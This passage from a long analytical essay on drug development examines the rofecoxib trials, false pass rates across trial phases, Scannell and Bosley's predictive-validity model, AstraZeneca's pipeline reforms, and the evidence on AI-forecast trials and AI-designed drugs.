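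No company runs a trial of 326,000 people before approval. Phase III trials would therefore almost always miss one extra heart attack per 1,000 patients if heart attacks were already fairly common among the patients. These calculations also assume that everyone takes the drug long enough for the harm to appear, which was not true of the early fialuridine trials.

### VIGOR and APPROVe

After approval, Merck ran VIGOR to confirm that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. The trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis for a median of nine months. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer stomach or bowel events, at 2.1 per 100 patient-years compared with 4.5 on naproxen. (One patient-year is one person followed for one year.) But their rate of serious clot-related events was higher, at 1.67 per 100 patient-years compared with 0.70 on naproxen, according to GPnotebook's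 *VIGOR study*.

VIGOR had no placebo group, because patients with rheumatoid arthritis would have suffered without any pain relief. The difference could therefore mean that rofecoxib caused clots or that naproxen prevented them. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to cut clot-related events by 58%, but observational studies suggested that it reduced heart attacks by about 14%. The rofecoxib dose was also high, at 50 mg a day, twice the maximum recommended for long-term use, so ordinary doses might still have been safe.

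The published results made rofecoxib look somewhat safer than it was, because the data submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, later disclosed the omission in *Expression of Concern*.

In April 2002, the FDA added the VIGOR findings to the label. The drug stayed on sale while Merck continued several placebo-controlled trials for other diseases. One of these was APPROVe, which tested whether three years of rofecoxib would stop bowel polyps from coming back. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) describe its results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*:

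| | Rofecoxib, 25 mg a day | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patients with a confirmed clot-related event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The relative risk was 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September 2004 and told the agency the next day that it would withdraw Vioxx voluntarily. The trial ended on 30 September, about two months early.

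These rates help explain why the approval trials had missed the problem. If the 5,000 patients had taken rofecoxib for an average of three months (the true average may have been different), they would have contributed 1,250 patient-years. At APPROVe's rates, they would have had about 19 clot-related events instead of the 10 expected without the drug. A placebo group with a fifth as many patient-years would have had about two events, and two more would have erased the apparent difference in rates.

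Merck's pooled analysis of 23 rofecoxib trials found no significant increase in cardiovascular risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. It covered more than 28,000 patients but only a little over 14,000 patient-years, or about six months per patient. A different pooled analysis, of 18 randomised trials, found that patients on rofecoxib already had 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack by the end of 2000. Although that estimate was based on only 52 heart attacks and had a confidence interval of 1.2 to 4.3, it was a reason to act well before 2004.

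### Whether the harm took eighteen months to appear

Bresalier and colleagues originally reported that the extra risk from rofecoxib became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. In the first 18 months, 22 patients on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo had clot-related events, compared with 24 and 6 afterwards. But the event rate on rofecoxib rose only from 1.33 to 1.71 per 100 patient-years, while the rate on placebo fell from 1.13 to 0.38. Most of the gap after 18 months came from the fall in the placebo group, which has no obvious biological explanation and may well have been due to chance.

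The timing mattered in court because Merck argued that short-term use had been safe. In 2006, the journal removed two references to the 18-month delay and weakened two others because Merck had made a statistical error (Prakash 2006, NPR). The journal's statistical consultant said the data could not show that a shorter course was safe (NEJM 2006). The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found that the relative risk did not change substantially over time and that the data were compatible with an early increase in risk.

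So the earlier rofecoxib trials may have recorded too few events to reveal a risk that was there from the start, whereas fialuridine's harm was slow to develop. A long trial helps in either case, because it gives a slow harm time to appear and collects more events from the same number of patients.

An excess of 0.72 events per 100 patient-years is too small for a doctor with a few dozen Vioxx patients to notice, but it would mean about 7,200 extra events for every million people who took the drug for a year. Graham (2004), an FDA scientist, cited an estimate of nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, and called it extremely conservative. The estimate came from an observational study that compared Vioxx with the similar drug Celebrex, so it depends on how well the study adjusted for differences between patients.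 If Celebrex also causes heart attacks, as one trial suggested, the estimate would be too low.

### Twenty-two disagreements between Phase II and Phase III

Torcetrapib is one of the 22 cases in the FDA's 2017 report, which covers drugs, vaccines and medical devices that looked promising in Phase II and then disappointed in Phase III. Phase III failed to confirm efficacy alone in 14 cases, safety alone in one, and both in seven, so efficacy was a problem in 21 cases and safety in eight.

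These proportions can't be used as rates. The FDA chose the cases from a larger pool to cover a wide range of products and diseases, and the report expressly says that it is not an analysis of success rates. It was also making a case for Phase III at a time when there was growing interest in approving products without it. (The pass rates discussed earlier are a much better guide to how often a Phase II success fails in Phase III.)

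The cases are more useful for showing how promising results go wrong. Semagacestat, an Alzheimer's drug from Eli Lilly, is the closest case to torcetrapib. In Phase II, it lowered the amount of amyloid-beta, a protein linked to the disease, in patients' blood. It did so again in a Phase III trial of more than 1,500 patients, but the thinking and daily functioning of patients taking it declined more than those of patients on placebo, and their risk of skin cancer at least doubled.

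Even a trial that measures the right outcome can give a misleading result. In a placebo-controlled trial of 399 people with bleeding in the brain, the clotting drug NovoSeven reduced deaths and left patients less disabled after 90 days. A trial about twice as large found neither benefit, although the drug did make bleeds smaller. It also caused more unwanted clots. After the cancer drug figitumumab failed in Phase III, Pfizer retracted the Phase II paper because researchers had not confirmed that tumours had shrunk in all the patients counted as responding.

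### Safety problems after approval

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on an American drug label) and FDA safety communications. At least one of these affected 71 drugs (32%), and the first typically came about four years after approval. Only three of the 123 actions were withdrawals, so about 1.4% of the drugs left the market for safety reasons.

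Neither 32% nor 1.4% is quite the false pass rate of approval, partly because both are shares of all approved drugs rather than of flawed ones. A new boxed warning often means that doctors should monitor patients more closely or avoid giving the drug to certain people, and the drug may still do far more good than harm. The count also leaves out any harm that nobody has noticed yet. Downing acknowledged that the study could not show whether the "right number" of safety problems was being found (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*).

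The number also depends on what researchers count. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) that the FDA had approved early, usually based on surrogate endpoints. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count in their 32%. By that narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had a safety action, including two withdrawals, although the follow-up was shorter.

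Whether harms are found also depends on how hard people look for them. Of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the 39 others. The FDA may have asked for these analyses when it was already worried about a drug, but some of the other drugs probably have problems that nobody has looked for.

### Approval as a standard for judging earlier tests

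The earlier estimates of false pass rates treated all 67 approved drugs as sound. At Downing's rates, about one of the 67 would be withdrawn for safety reasons, and 21 would have a later safety action of some kind. With the other assumptions unchanged, counting those drugs as flawed gives these false pass rates:

| Approved drugs counted as flawed | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
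| None | 44% | 16% | 9% |
| 1 of 67 | 44% | 16% | 11% |
| 21 of 67 | 45% | 20% | 31% |

The last row is too pessimistic, since most of those drugs are still worth having.

Using approval as the standard can also make a good test look bad. If a laboratory test had flagged rofecoxib as dangerous in 1998, anyone checking the result against FDA approvals would have counted it as a false alarm until the drug was withdrawn in September 2004. Approval is a better standard for tests of whether a drug works, because Phase III trials are designed to measure that. For tests meant to predict rare or slow harms, the drug's record after several years on the market would be a fairer standard.

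## AstraZeneca's pipeline: better screens compared with more screens

A drug company that wants fewer late failures can screen more molecules, add more tests, or find tests that better predict results in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used a mathematical model to compare these options. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, while most drug discovery tools became far faster and cheaper. During the 1980s and 1990s, for example, the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. They suggested that the tests in use had become slightly worse at predicting results in patients, and that this was enough to cancel out the gains in speed.

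AstraZeneca is a good company to compare with the model. It advanced many weak candidates between 2005 and 2010, published a frank review of what went wrong, and then changed how it chose which candidates to advance.

### Multiplying the odds

Scannell and Bosley start with the odds that a candidate is sound, meaning the number of sound candidates divided by the number of flawed ones. Each stage of testing multiplies those odds:

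odds after the stage = odds before it × (share of sound candidates passed ÷ share of flawed candidates passed)

Suppose a company has 10 sound candidates and 990 flawed ones. A test that passes 80% of the sound candidates and 10% of the flawed ones leaves 8 sound and 99 flawed, which multiplies the odds that a candidate is sound by eight. A second test with the same rates leaves 6.4 sound and 9.9 flawed on average, so 39% of the survivors are sound, up from 1% at the start.

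In the notation used earlier, the multiplier is (1 − *s*) ÷ *f*. If a test passes 30% of the sound candidates and 30% of the flawed ones, the multiplier is 1. Such a test is no better than choosing candidates at random, although it looks demanding because it rejects 70% of them.

The rates used for a later test have to be those among the candidates that reach it. A flawed candidate that passed one test may have some feature that will also get it past the next. Two tests that each multiply the odds by eight alone will therefore usually multiply them by less than 64 together.

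### What a correlation of 0.1 is worth

Scannell and Bosley describe how good a test is by its predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between candidates' scores on the test and their results on the outcome that matters, across so many candidates that chance errors average out. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the candidates perfectly, and 0 means its ranking is useless.

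In the model, test scores and patient outcomes both follow a bell curve. The company selects every candidate that scores above a cut-off on the test, and a candidate is sound if its outcome in patients would be above another cut-off. Screening more molecules helps because the company can be choosier, taking the best of 100,000 instead of 10,000.

Suppose one molecule in 100 is sound. The model then gives these results:

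| Correlation with the outcome in patients | Molecules screened for each one selected | Share of selected molecules that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 100,000 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 35% |

Raising the correlation by 0.1 helps more here than screening ten times as many molecules. Scannell and Bosley found the same over much, but not all, of the range they examined. If the company starts by selecting one molecule in 100 at a correlation of 0.4, about 9% of its selections are sound. Screening ten times as many molecules raises that to 14%, slightly more than the 13% it would get by raising the correlation to 0.5 instead.

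When test scores correlate very weakly with results in patients, extra screening hardly helps. The top molecules on such a test score well mostly because of something that doesn't matter in patients, so a higher cut-off mainly selects molecules with more of it.

A difference of 0.1 is also very hard to notice. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues write in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that researchers would need hundreds of candidates to distinguish confidently between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7. If all the work before Phase I is treated as one large test, they estimate that this difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate entering Phase I. Companies have understandably tended to manage the number of molecules they screen instead, because it is easy to count.

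### Several tests in a row

Scannell and Bosley also modelled a company that uses several similar tests one after another. In their example, a tenth of the candidates are sound, and each test has a cut-off that a tenth of the original candidates would pass. Every test has the same correlation with the outcome in patients and with each of the other tests.

| Tests | Correlation | Candidates screened per success | Share of sound candidates kept |
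|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | 14 | 71% |
| Two | 0.7 | 33 | 30% |
| Three | 0.6 | 70 | 14% |
| Four | 0.3 | 739 | 1.4% |

One in ten candidates is sound, so with perfect tests the company would need ten candidates per success. The last column shows the share of sound candidates the company keeps, which is ten divided by the number of candidates it needs per success. At 14 candidates per success, that share is 10 ÷ 14, or 71%.

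A single test with a correlation of 0.9 keeps more of the sound candidates than two tests at 0.7 or three at 0.6, and a larger share of the candidates it selects are sound.

After four tests with a correlation of 0.3, 52% of the selected candidates are still flawed, down from 90% at the start, and the process is very wasteful. A company that began with 739 candidates would have about 74 sound ones. After four rounds of testing, it would have about two candidates left, one of them sound, and would have discarded the other 73 sound ones. With four tests at a correlation of 0.9, 9% of the selected candidates would be flawed, and the company would need 22 candidates per success.

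Adding a test can even make the selection worse. Suppose 100 cancer drug candidates have killed tumour cells in a dish, and 30 of them would work in patients. The other 70 passed mostly because they exploit a weakness of that cell line that patients' tumours don't share. The company then tests all 100 in mice implanted with the same cells. The cells still have the weakness, so 60 of the 70 pass. Only 15 of the 30 that would work in patients pass, because they don't exploit the weakness and so shrink these tumours less. The share of candidates that would work in patients has therefore fallen from 30% to 20%.

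After the mouse test, 15 of the 75 remaining candidates are sound, or 20%, down from 30%. The multiplier is 0.50 ÷ 0.86, or 0.58. But the company's scientists would probably be pleased with the test, since it confirmed 75% of the results from the dish.

In Scannell and Bosley's model, this can happen when the second test correlates strongly with the first and only weakly with the outcome in patients. Among candidates that did well on the first test, a high score on the second is then bad news, because it suggests that they did well for the wrong reason. Agreement between laboratory tests is therefore poor evidence that either predicts anything about patients. (The many NXY-059 studies in healthy animals agreed with one another too.)

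The most useful addition is a test that correlates with patient outcomes but not with the tests a company already has. This is why it helps to combine measurements of toxicity, absorption and efficacy. But few candidates do well on several unrelated tests, so the company has to start with more candidates.

### Limits of the model

Scannell and colleagues say the model suits searches where fewer than about 10% of candidates are good. It is therefore more relevant to laboratory and animal tests than to human trials, especially Phase III, where a large share of candidates may be good.

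The bell curve is another simplification, though Scannell and Bosley often, but not always, got similar results with other distributions. A more serious worry is that a correlation measured across all candidates may not hold among the top scorers. In a screen of 100,000 molecules, the top few might include some that score well only because they interfere with the assay's equipment. If so, taking the best of a larger number would help even less than the model predicts.

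The comparisons between one, two and three tests also assume that every test has the same correlation. Two tests and an outcome actually involve six separate numbers (three cut-offs and three correlations), and four tests and an outcome involve fifteen.

Nobody knows most of those numbers, because companies don't give patients the candidates that a test rejected. False pass rates are hard to measure for the same reason. Scannell and colleagues compare predictive validity to dark matter, because theory implies that it is important but it is nearly impossible to observe directly.

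Scannell and Bosley suggest that companies should at least make structured expert estimates of how valid a test is, breaking that question into smaller ones. They also recommend assembling standard collections of drugs with known effects and running them through different tests. The liver-chip study described earlier did something like this, although its researchers chose drugs that had already passed animal tests.

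An example from antibacterial research fits the model. Around 1930, researchers looking for antibacterial drugs tested a few hundred compounds in living animals. According to Scannell and colleagues, this was more productive than screening about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets around 2000. The later screens tested whether a compound bound to a bacterial protein, which is a much narrower test than whether it cured an infected animal.

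Researchers in the 1930s may also have found the easy antibiotics first. Scannell and Bosley dislike this explanation because people often judge how easy a drug was to find by how quickly someone found it, which is circular. They suggest instead that companies stop using good tests once those tests have led to effective drugs. Laboratory models of stomach acid led to effective ulcer drugs, which became cheap generics, so companies had little reason to keep using the models. Cancer cell lines stayed in use for decades because they had not led to similarly effective drugs. The average quality of the tests in use would then fall over time even if no individual test got worse. The hypothesis is plausible, but the historical examples don't establish how much of the rise in costs it explains.

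### AstraZeneca from 2005 to 2010

AstraZeneca reviewed 142 of its small-molecule projects from these years. BioPharma Dive compares its pass rates with the industry's:

| Phase | AstraZeneca | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 59% | 48% |
| Phase II | 15% | 29% |
| Phase III | 60% | 67% |

AstraZeneca moved a larger share of its candidates into Phase II than the industry did, but a smaller share reached Phase III. Of every 100 candidates entering Phase I at AstraZeneca, 59 reached Phase II and about nine reached Phase III, compared with 48 and 14 for the industry.

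A high Phase I pass rate was therefore not an achievement. In *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection*, Krol (2014) explains that the company judged its research teams by the number of compounds in active testing. This gave the teams a reason to advance any candidate that met the minimum standard of evidence.

In an interview with Pharmafocus, the AstraZeneca executive Jan Lundberg described a large reduction in waste. In 2000, the company had to abandon about 40% of the candidates it was considering for clinical development, usually because of possible safety problems. By 2007 it was discontinuing just 12%, and a record 36 candidates entered Phase I that year, up from 22 the year before. Fewer rejections would be good news if the candidates had improved, but the company's Phase II results suggest that many of its failures had just moved to a more expensive stage.

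Unacceptable safety was the main reason for closing more than half of the projects that were stopped, according to BioPharma Dive, and lack of efficacy was the next most common. Krol reports that in 40% of the efficacy failures, the teams had no data clearly linking the target to the disease, or no well-validated animal model of the disease. Even in the later part of Phase II, more than 40% of teams had little confidence in their targets.

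The company also had back-up molecules to replace the leading candidate if it failed, but many differed only slightly from it. One project had seven back-ups, and all failed because of the same toxicity finding in preclinical tests. Each back-up had counted as much as an entirely new idea in a tally of active compounds.

Hindsight may have distorted the review's evidence about confidence, though not its pass rates. AstraZeneca assessed each project with a survey of about 200 questions, and people who know that a drug has failed may remember having had more doubts than they did.

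### The five-part framework

AstraZeneca revised its strategy in 2011. AstraZeneca (2021) describes the resulting framework as five things that a project has to get right:

- **Target:** the target has a strong link to the disease.
- **Tissue:** enough of the drug reaches the intended tissue and has the right effect there.
- **Safety:** the company establishes safety as far as possible before human trials, using tests based on human biology.
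- **Patient:** trials enrol the people most likely to benefit.
- **Commercial potential:** the drug offers something that existing treatments don't.

A company can use the framework to check whether its tests all address the same question. A candidate might have excellent results for tissue exposure and safety without any evidence that its target matters in people. According to *In Vitro Cancer Models*, the review also called for a sixth element, the right culture, because volume-based goals had discouraged teams from trying to understand their targets' biology.

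AstraZeneca's head of translational safety, Paul Morgan, presented the drug AZD9291 as a successful example in the conference slides *Improving Productivity in Pharmaceutical Research and Development* (2015). Some lung cancers grow because of a mutation in the protein EGFR. Older drugs block the mutant protein, but the tumour can acquire a further mutation, T790M, that makes it resistant. AstraZeneca designed AZD9291 to block the resistant protein while mostly sparing the normal one.

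Earlier molecules in the series also bound the insulin receptor, which could have raised patients' blood sugar. The chemists modified the molecule until it bound that receptor about 60 times more weakly. The company then tested it in patients whose tumours had the T790M mutation, and the tumours shrank in 59% of 157 patients. AstraZeneca chose the molecule in 2012, treated the first patient in 2013 and was preparing to apply for approval by the middle of 2015. The drug, osimertinib, is now a standard treatment.

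This was fast, but the target was unusually low-risk. Older drugs had already shown that blocking EGFR shrinks these tumours, so AstraZeneca knew far more about the target's role in patients than a team working on a new target would.

Morgan's other example was AZD3839, a failure that the company caught early. Preclinical tests suggested that the drug might disturb the heart's rhythm, so researchers included extra heart monitoring in the first human trial. The doses that affected the intended biological marker proved too close to those that affected the heart, and the company stopped development. That lowered AstraZeneca's Phase I pass rate, but it was a better result than another Phase II failure.

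### From 4% to 19%

AstraZeneca reports that the share of its candidates that made it from preclinical testing to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. BioPharma Dive gives 2% for the earlier period, but it counts drugs that reached the market. AstraZeneca was still citing this improvement in January 2021.

If both figures are right, the odds of success rose from 4:96 to 19:81, or by a factor of 5.6. Suppose one molecule in 100 is sound and AstraZeneca selects one in 1,000. In Scannell and Bosley's model, the correlation between the company's judgement and results in patients would then have to rise from about 0.18 to about 0.46, which is much more than a small improvement in one test. The correlation would have to rise less if the company also began with better targets, so that a larger share of its molecules were sound.

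The early results support the idea that AstraZeneca got better at choosing drug candidates. Krol reports that by 2014 the preclinical and Phase II success rates had risen, while the Phase I rate, which had been high, had fallen. If the company had only switched to easier projects, the Phase I rate should probably have risen too. If teams had started stopping weak candidates sooner, one would expect the Phase I rate to fall and the Phase II rate to rise.

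The preclinical rate is harder to interpret. Morgan's slides show that safety problems stopped 27% of candidates in preclinical testing in 2005–2010 and 12% in 2011–2014. He credits earlier detection of hazards, which lets chemists fix or drop a molecule before it becomes an official candidate. He may well be right, but Lundberg had described a similar fall, also to 12%, just before the company's worst results became known. The two counts must use different definitions, since they give different rates for the years around 2007. The later fall is more convincing only because Phase II results improved too.

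Several other things could have contributed to the gain. AstraZeneca had been doing worse than its rivals, and a company that has had an unusually bad run tends to improve even if it changes nothing. This probably explains only a small part of the gain, because moving to the industry's average pass rate in all three phases would have raised AstraZeneca's overall success rate only from 4% to about 7%.

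The whole industry may also have been improving. *The endless frontier*, a 2020 analysis of research productivity, found that failure rates had fallen at every stage, although the change in Phase III was not statistically significant. It suggests better evidence for targets and better patient selection as possible reasons. Chancellor's figures show the opposite trend over a longer period, so it is unclear how much of AstraZeneca's gain was part of an industry-wide improvement.

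A company can also raise its success rate by running fewer projects. Krol notes that AstraZeneca's early portfolio had become much smaller in three years. Suppose a company has 100 candidates, of which four are sound, and its scientists already know which 79 look worst. If they drop those 79 without losing a sound one, the success rate rises from 4% to 19%, but the company still gets four drugs. Patients benefit only if the company spends the savings on something better. Dropping the weak candidates is still an improvement in decision-making, but it requires only a willingness to act on existing test results, without any new tests.

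BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and argues that new biology would be a more informative test. The success rate for targets like EGFR is a poor guide to how the framework would perform on a protein that no successful drug has acted on.

AstraZeneca's choice of diseases probably mattered less than one might expect. By 2021 the company was concentrating on cancer; heart, kidney and metabolic disease; and respiratory and immune disease. It took on neuroscience projects only when an opportunity arose. In Chancellor's data, however, neurology programmes succeed slightly more often than cancer programmes, despite neuroscience's reputation for failure. A company would not raise its average success rate by moving from neurology to cancer unless it also changed the kind of cancer drugs it made.

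By AstraZeneca's own account, the share of its pipeline using precision medicine, which matches drugs to patients likely to respond, rose from 10% in 2009 to 90%. Wong and colleagues' comparison of programmes with and without biomarker selection suggests that this change could explain much of the improvement. If so, that part of the improvement would be a success for the framework, since choosing the right patients is one of its five parts, but not for laboratory screening.

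Few candidates get from selection to the end of Phase III in five years, so the 19% must largely combine results from different projects at different stages, as the industry's pass rates do. Some of the drugs that passed Phase III in 2012–2016 would have started under the old system. The people who reported the improvement were AstraZeneca employees and shareholders, and the first review came out while the company was resisting a takeover by Pfizer. The figures may still be right, but an independent count would be more persuasive.

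Replying to a critic in *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out that AstraZeneca changed its target selection, drug modelling, biomarkers, patient selection and safety tests over the same period, so we can't tell from its success rate which of those changes helped. The case is decent evidence that choosing more carefully is better than advancing more candidates, but much weaker evidence for any particular test.

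### Fixing absorption and metabolism

The industry had already greatly reduced one cause of failure in the 1990s. A drug can fail because the gut doesn't absorb it or the liver breaks it down too quickly. According to Filipova and colleagues, Kola and Landis reported in 2004 that problems of this kind caused about 40% of failures in 1991 and less than 10% in 2000. Yet in the decade series discussed earlier, the overall failure rate was higher in the 1990s and 2000s than in the 1980s.

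The repair could have had a real effect that is still hard to see. Suppose 100 candidates enter human trials and 90 fail, 36 of them (40%) because of poor absorption or metabolism. Of the 64 candidates without that problem, ten succeed, or 16%.

If chemists fixed the problem in all 36, those molecules would still have to be safe and effective. If they were as good as the rest in these respects, 16% of them would succeed, adding between five and six successes. The total failure rate would fall from 90% to about 84%, even though the chemists had removed the cause of 40% of failures. The other 30 molecules would fail for a different reason, perhaps later and at greater expense.

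A six-point gain would be easy to miss in surveys whose figures for the same years differ by several points, especially if companies were moving to harder diseases at the same time. In criticizing Filipova and colleagues, Groenen cites the 1990s as evidence that failures shifted from one cause to another. They reply that Kola and Landis offered this only as a possibility. The calculation suggests that some such shift is almost inevitable when candidates can have more than one flaw.

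It also shows why each cause's share of failures is a poor measure of progress. The shares must add up to 100%, so when one shrinks, others grow, even if no more drugs are failing for those reasons.

### Human genetic evidence

Genetic evidence addresses a different weakness, the choice of target. Some people inherit a gene variant that makes a protein less active throughout their lives. If these people get a disease less often, a drug that blocks the protein has a better chance of preventing or treating it. Because this evidence comes from people, it avoids the differences between species that can make animal tests misleading. People also inherit variants roughly at random, so comparing people with and without the variant is a little like running a randomized trial.

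Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that targets with human genetic support succeed more often. AstraZeneca's own review was consistent with this. According to Krol, among the company's Phase II projects where the team reported a known genetic link between the target and the disease, only 27% had failed. This figure can't be compared directly with the company's 15% Phase II pass rate, because the projects that had not failed presumably include some that were still running.

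In Scannell and Bosley's model, this is a good sort of test to add. Its results should correlate with patient outcomes and depend little on how well a molecule performs in a dish or a mouse, so it is unlikely to repeat the errors of those tests.

But genetic evidence is about the target, and a molecule with a good target can still be toxic or fail to reach the right tissue. Torcetrapib had genetic support but failed, partly because of its off-target effect. Genetic evidence is also much better when the variant lowers the rate of heart attacks than when it mostly changes a surrogate endpoint, as the variant behind torcetrapib did.

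Part of the advantage may also come from the diseases involved. Rare diseases caused by a single gene are easier to link to a target and to model in a laboratory. Common diseases tend to have weak or complicated genetic causes, as Scannell and Bosley note, so genetic evidence is often missing for the diseases where companies could use it most.

### Virtual trials and del-desiran

Some companies now offer to use AI to predict the results of human trials. In September 2026, Novartis's del-desiran, a drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, missed its goal in a late-stage trial. The company's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year, and its shares fell 11%. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, had predicted from a simulated trial in July that the benefit would be insignificant, according to a Reuters report that KSL published as *AI companies run virtual drug trials*.

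The company says its system uses DNA sequencing to simulate bodies that match a trial's entry criteria, then tests a model of the drug on them. It gave Reuters its forecasts for several high-profile trials before the results came out, and five of the first six were correct. Besides del-desiran, it correctly predicted disappointing results for two heart drugs and success for a melanoma vaccine and a pneumococcal vaccine.

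The company deserves a lot of credit for making its forecasts in advance, since it couldn't adjust them afterwards. The del-desiran forecast was also bold, judging by how surprised investors were. But someone who predicts that every late-stage trial will fail would also have got del-desiran right, and at Chancellor's Phase III pass rate would be correct about 45% of the time.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new forecasting system is good, meaning that it gets 85% of trials right, and a 90% chance that it is no better than a coin. One correct forecast raises the chance that it is good to 16%, and five out of six raise it to 32%. That is a respectable amount of evidence from six trials, but the system is still probably no better than a coin. Someone who started with a more favourable opinion would end up more confident.

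Someone guessing by coin flip would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time. If ten start-ups were guessing, there would be a 69% chance that at least one did this well, and journalists would be more interested in that one. The 95% confidence interval for five out of six runs from 36% to nearly 100%.

A coin flip is also a very low standard, because people who follow the industry can often make a sensible guess about Phase III from the Phase II results. A virtual trial is useful only if it adds to what they already know. If the simulation relies on the same theory of the disease as the drug's developers, it may contain the same mistakes, like the mouse test that used the same cells as the dish test.

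Forecasting these trials also differs from predictive validity as Scannell and Bosley define it, which is a correlation across a wide range of candidates. High-profile drugs in late-stage trials have already survived years of testing. A system that predicts their results well might do badly with molecules never tested in humans, for which there is much less data to build a simulation from. This matters because companies want to use simulations to decide which programmes to advance.

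BioinvestGPT could make a much stronger case by publishing a probability of success for every Phase III trial due to report in a given year and comparing its record with that of analysts who had the same public data. If it got 42 out of 50 right, the confidence interval would narrow to about 71% to 93%.

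## The first AI-designed drugs in human trials

Companies use machine learning to design drugs as well as to forecast trials. By 2025, investors had put more than $18 billion into over 200 biotechnology companies that promised to speed up development with AI, and 75 AI drugs and vaccines had entered human trials, according to Boston Consulting Group (BCG) figures in Fortune (2025). As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a tracker by an AI services vendor.

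Strictly, a molecule is AI-designed only if machine learning played the main role in generating or choosing its structure. Published counts of AI-designed drugs usually also include drugs for which AI chose only the target or the disease. A high pass rate among the drugs counted may therefore have little to do with how well AI designs molecules.

### The 2024 count

Jayatunga and colleagues published the most widely quoted pass rates in 2024. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds tested in people since 2015, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. Only 24 had finished Phase I by the end of 2023, and ten had Phase II results:

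| Phase | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval | Industry pass rate, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 68%–97% | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12%–74% | 28.0% |

The Phase II result is compatible with AI drugs doing much better or much worse than the industry. If their true pass rate were 28%, they would still have a 30% chance of at least four successes in ten.

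The Phase I result is harder to explain by luck. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of AI in cancer research, puts the industry's historical Phase I success rate at 40–65%. Even at 65%, the chance of at least 21 successes in 24 is about 1%.

But AI may not be the reason for the difference. The count included existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease, and these dominated the AI pipeline before 2020. A drug that people have already taken safely is likely to pass another Phase I trial. The compounds that had finished Phase I by 2023 would tend to be those that entered the pipeline earlier, so repurposed drugs may well be over-represented among the 24.

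The new molecules may also have been relatively safe choices. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that Bender and colleagues argue most AI programmes work on established biology and on chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. A company that chooses such projects will have a higher Phase I pass rate, but it might have had one without AI. The mix of diseases is a less likely explanation, because about half of the AI studies were in cancer, where drugs are less likely than average to be approved.

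A successful trial also doesn't always count as a pass in the industry's sense. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder from the British company Exscientia, became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials in January 2020. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that its developers dropped it after Phase I despite a favourable safety profile. The trial could be called a success, but Chancellor's method would count it as a failure because the programme stopped. If four of the 21 successes had ended this way, the pass rate would be 17 out of 24, or 71%.

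The analysis came from BCG, which summarized it in Meier, Markey and van Langen's *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* BCG advises drug companies, so it has some interest in AI looking useful, but it also published the unimpressive Phase II figure.

### IQVIA's comparison with similar companies

IQVIA's 2026 comparison is better in one important respect, because it sets AI-enabled programmes at small companies against other programmes at companies of the same type and size. Small companies often depend on one or two drugs, which gives them a strong reason to continue with one after a mediocre Phase I trial. Comparing their AI-enabled programmes with programmes at large companies could therefore make AI look better than it is.

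Over the latest three-year period, the AI-enabled programmes had a 75% Phase I success rate, which Roland calls a substantial advantage over the comparison group. Their Phase II success rate was similar to the other programmes'. Too few had reached the end of Phase III for a meaningful analysis.

IQVIA included only programmes where it had verified that AI was involved. Most often, AI had designed the molecule, typically against a known target. In fewer programmes AI had found the target, and in a handful it had done both. The rest used AI to choose the disease or the patients. Most of this evidence therefore seems to concern molecule design, although the 75% is an average over different uses of AI.

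Roland describes the group as "relatively small" but doesn't give its size, which matters because the uncertainty in the success rate depends on it. The 95% confidence interval would be 51% to 91% for 15 successes in 20 programmes, and 62% to 85% for 45 in 60. IQVIA also sells data and trial services to drug companies, including those that use AI.

Roland points out that if AI companies were simply pushing weak candidates through Phase I, more of them should fail in Phase II, as happened at AstraZeneca between 2005 and 2010.

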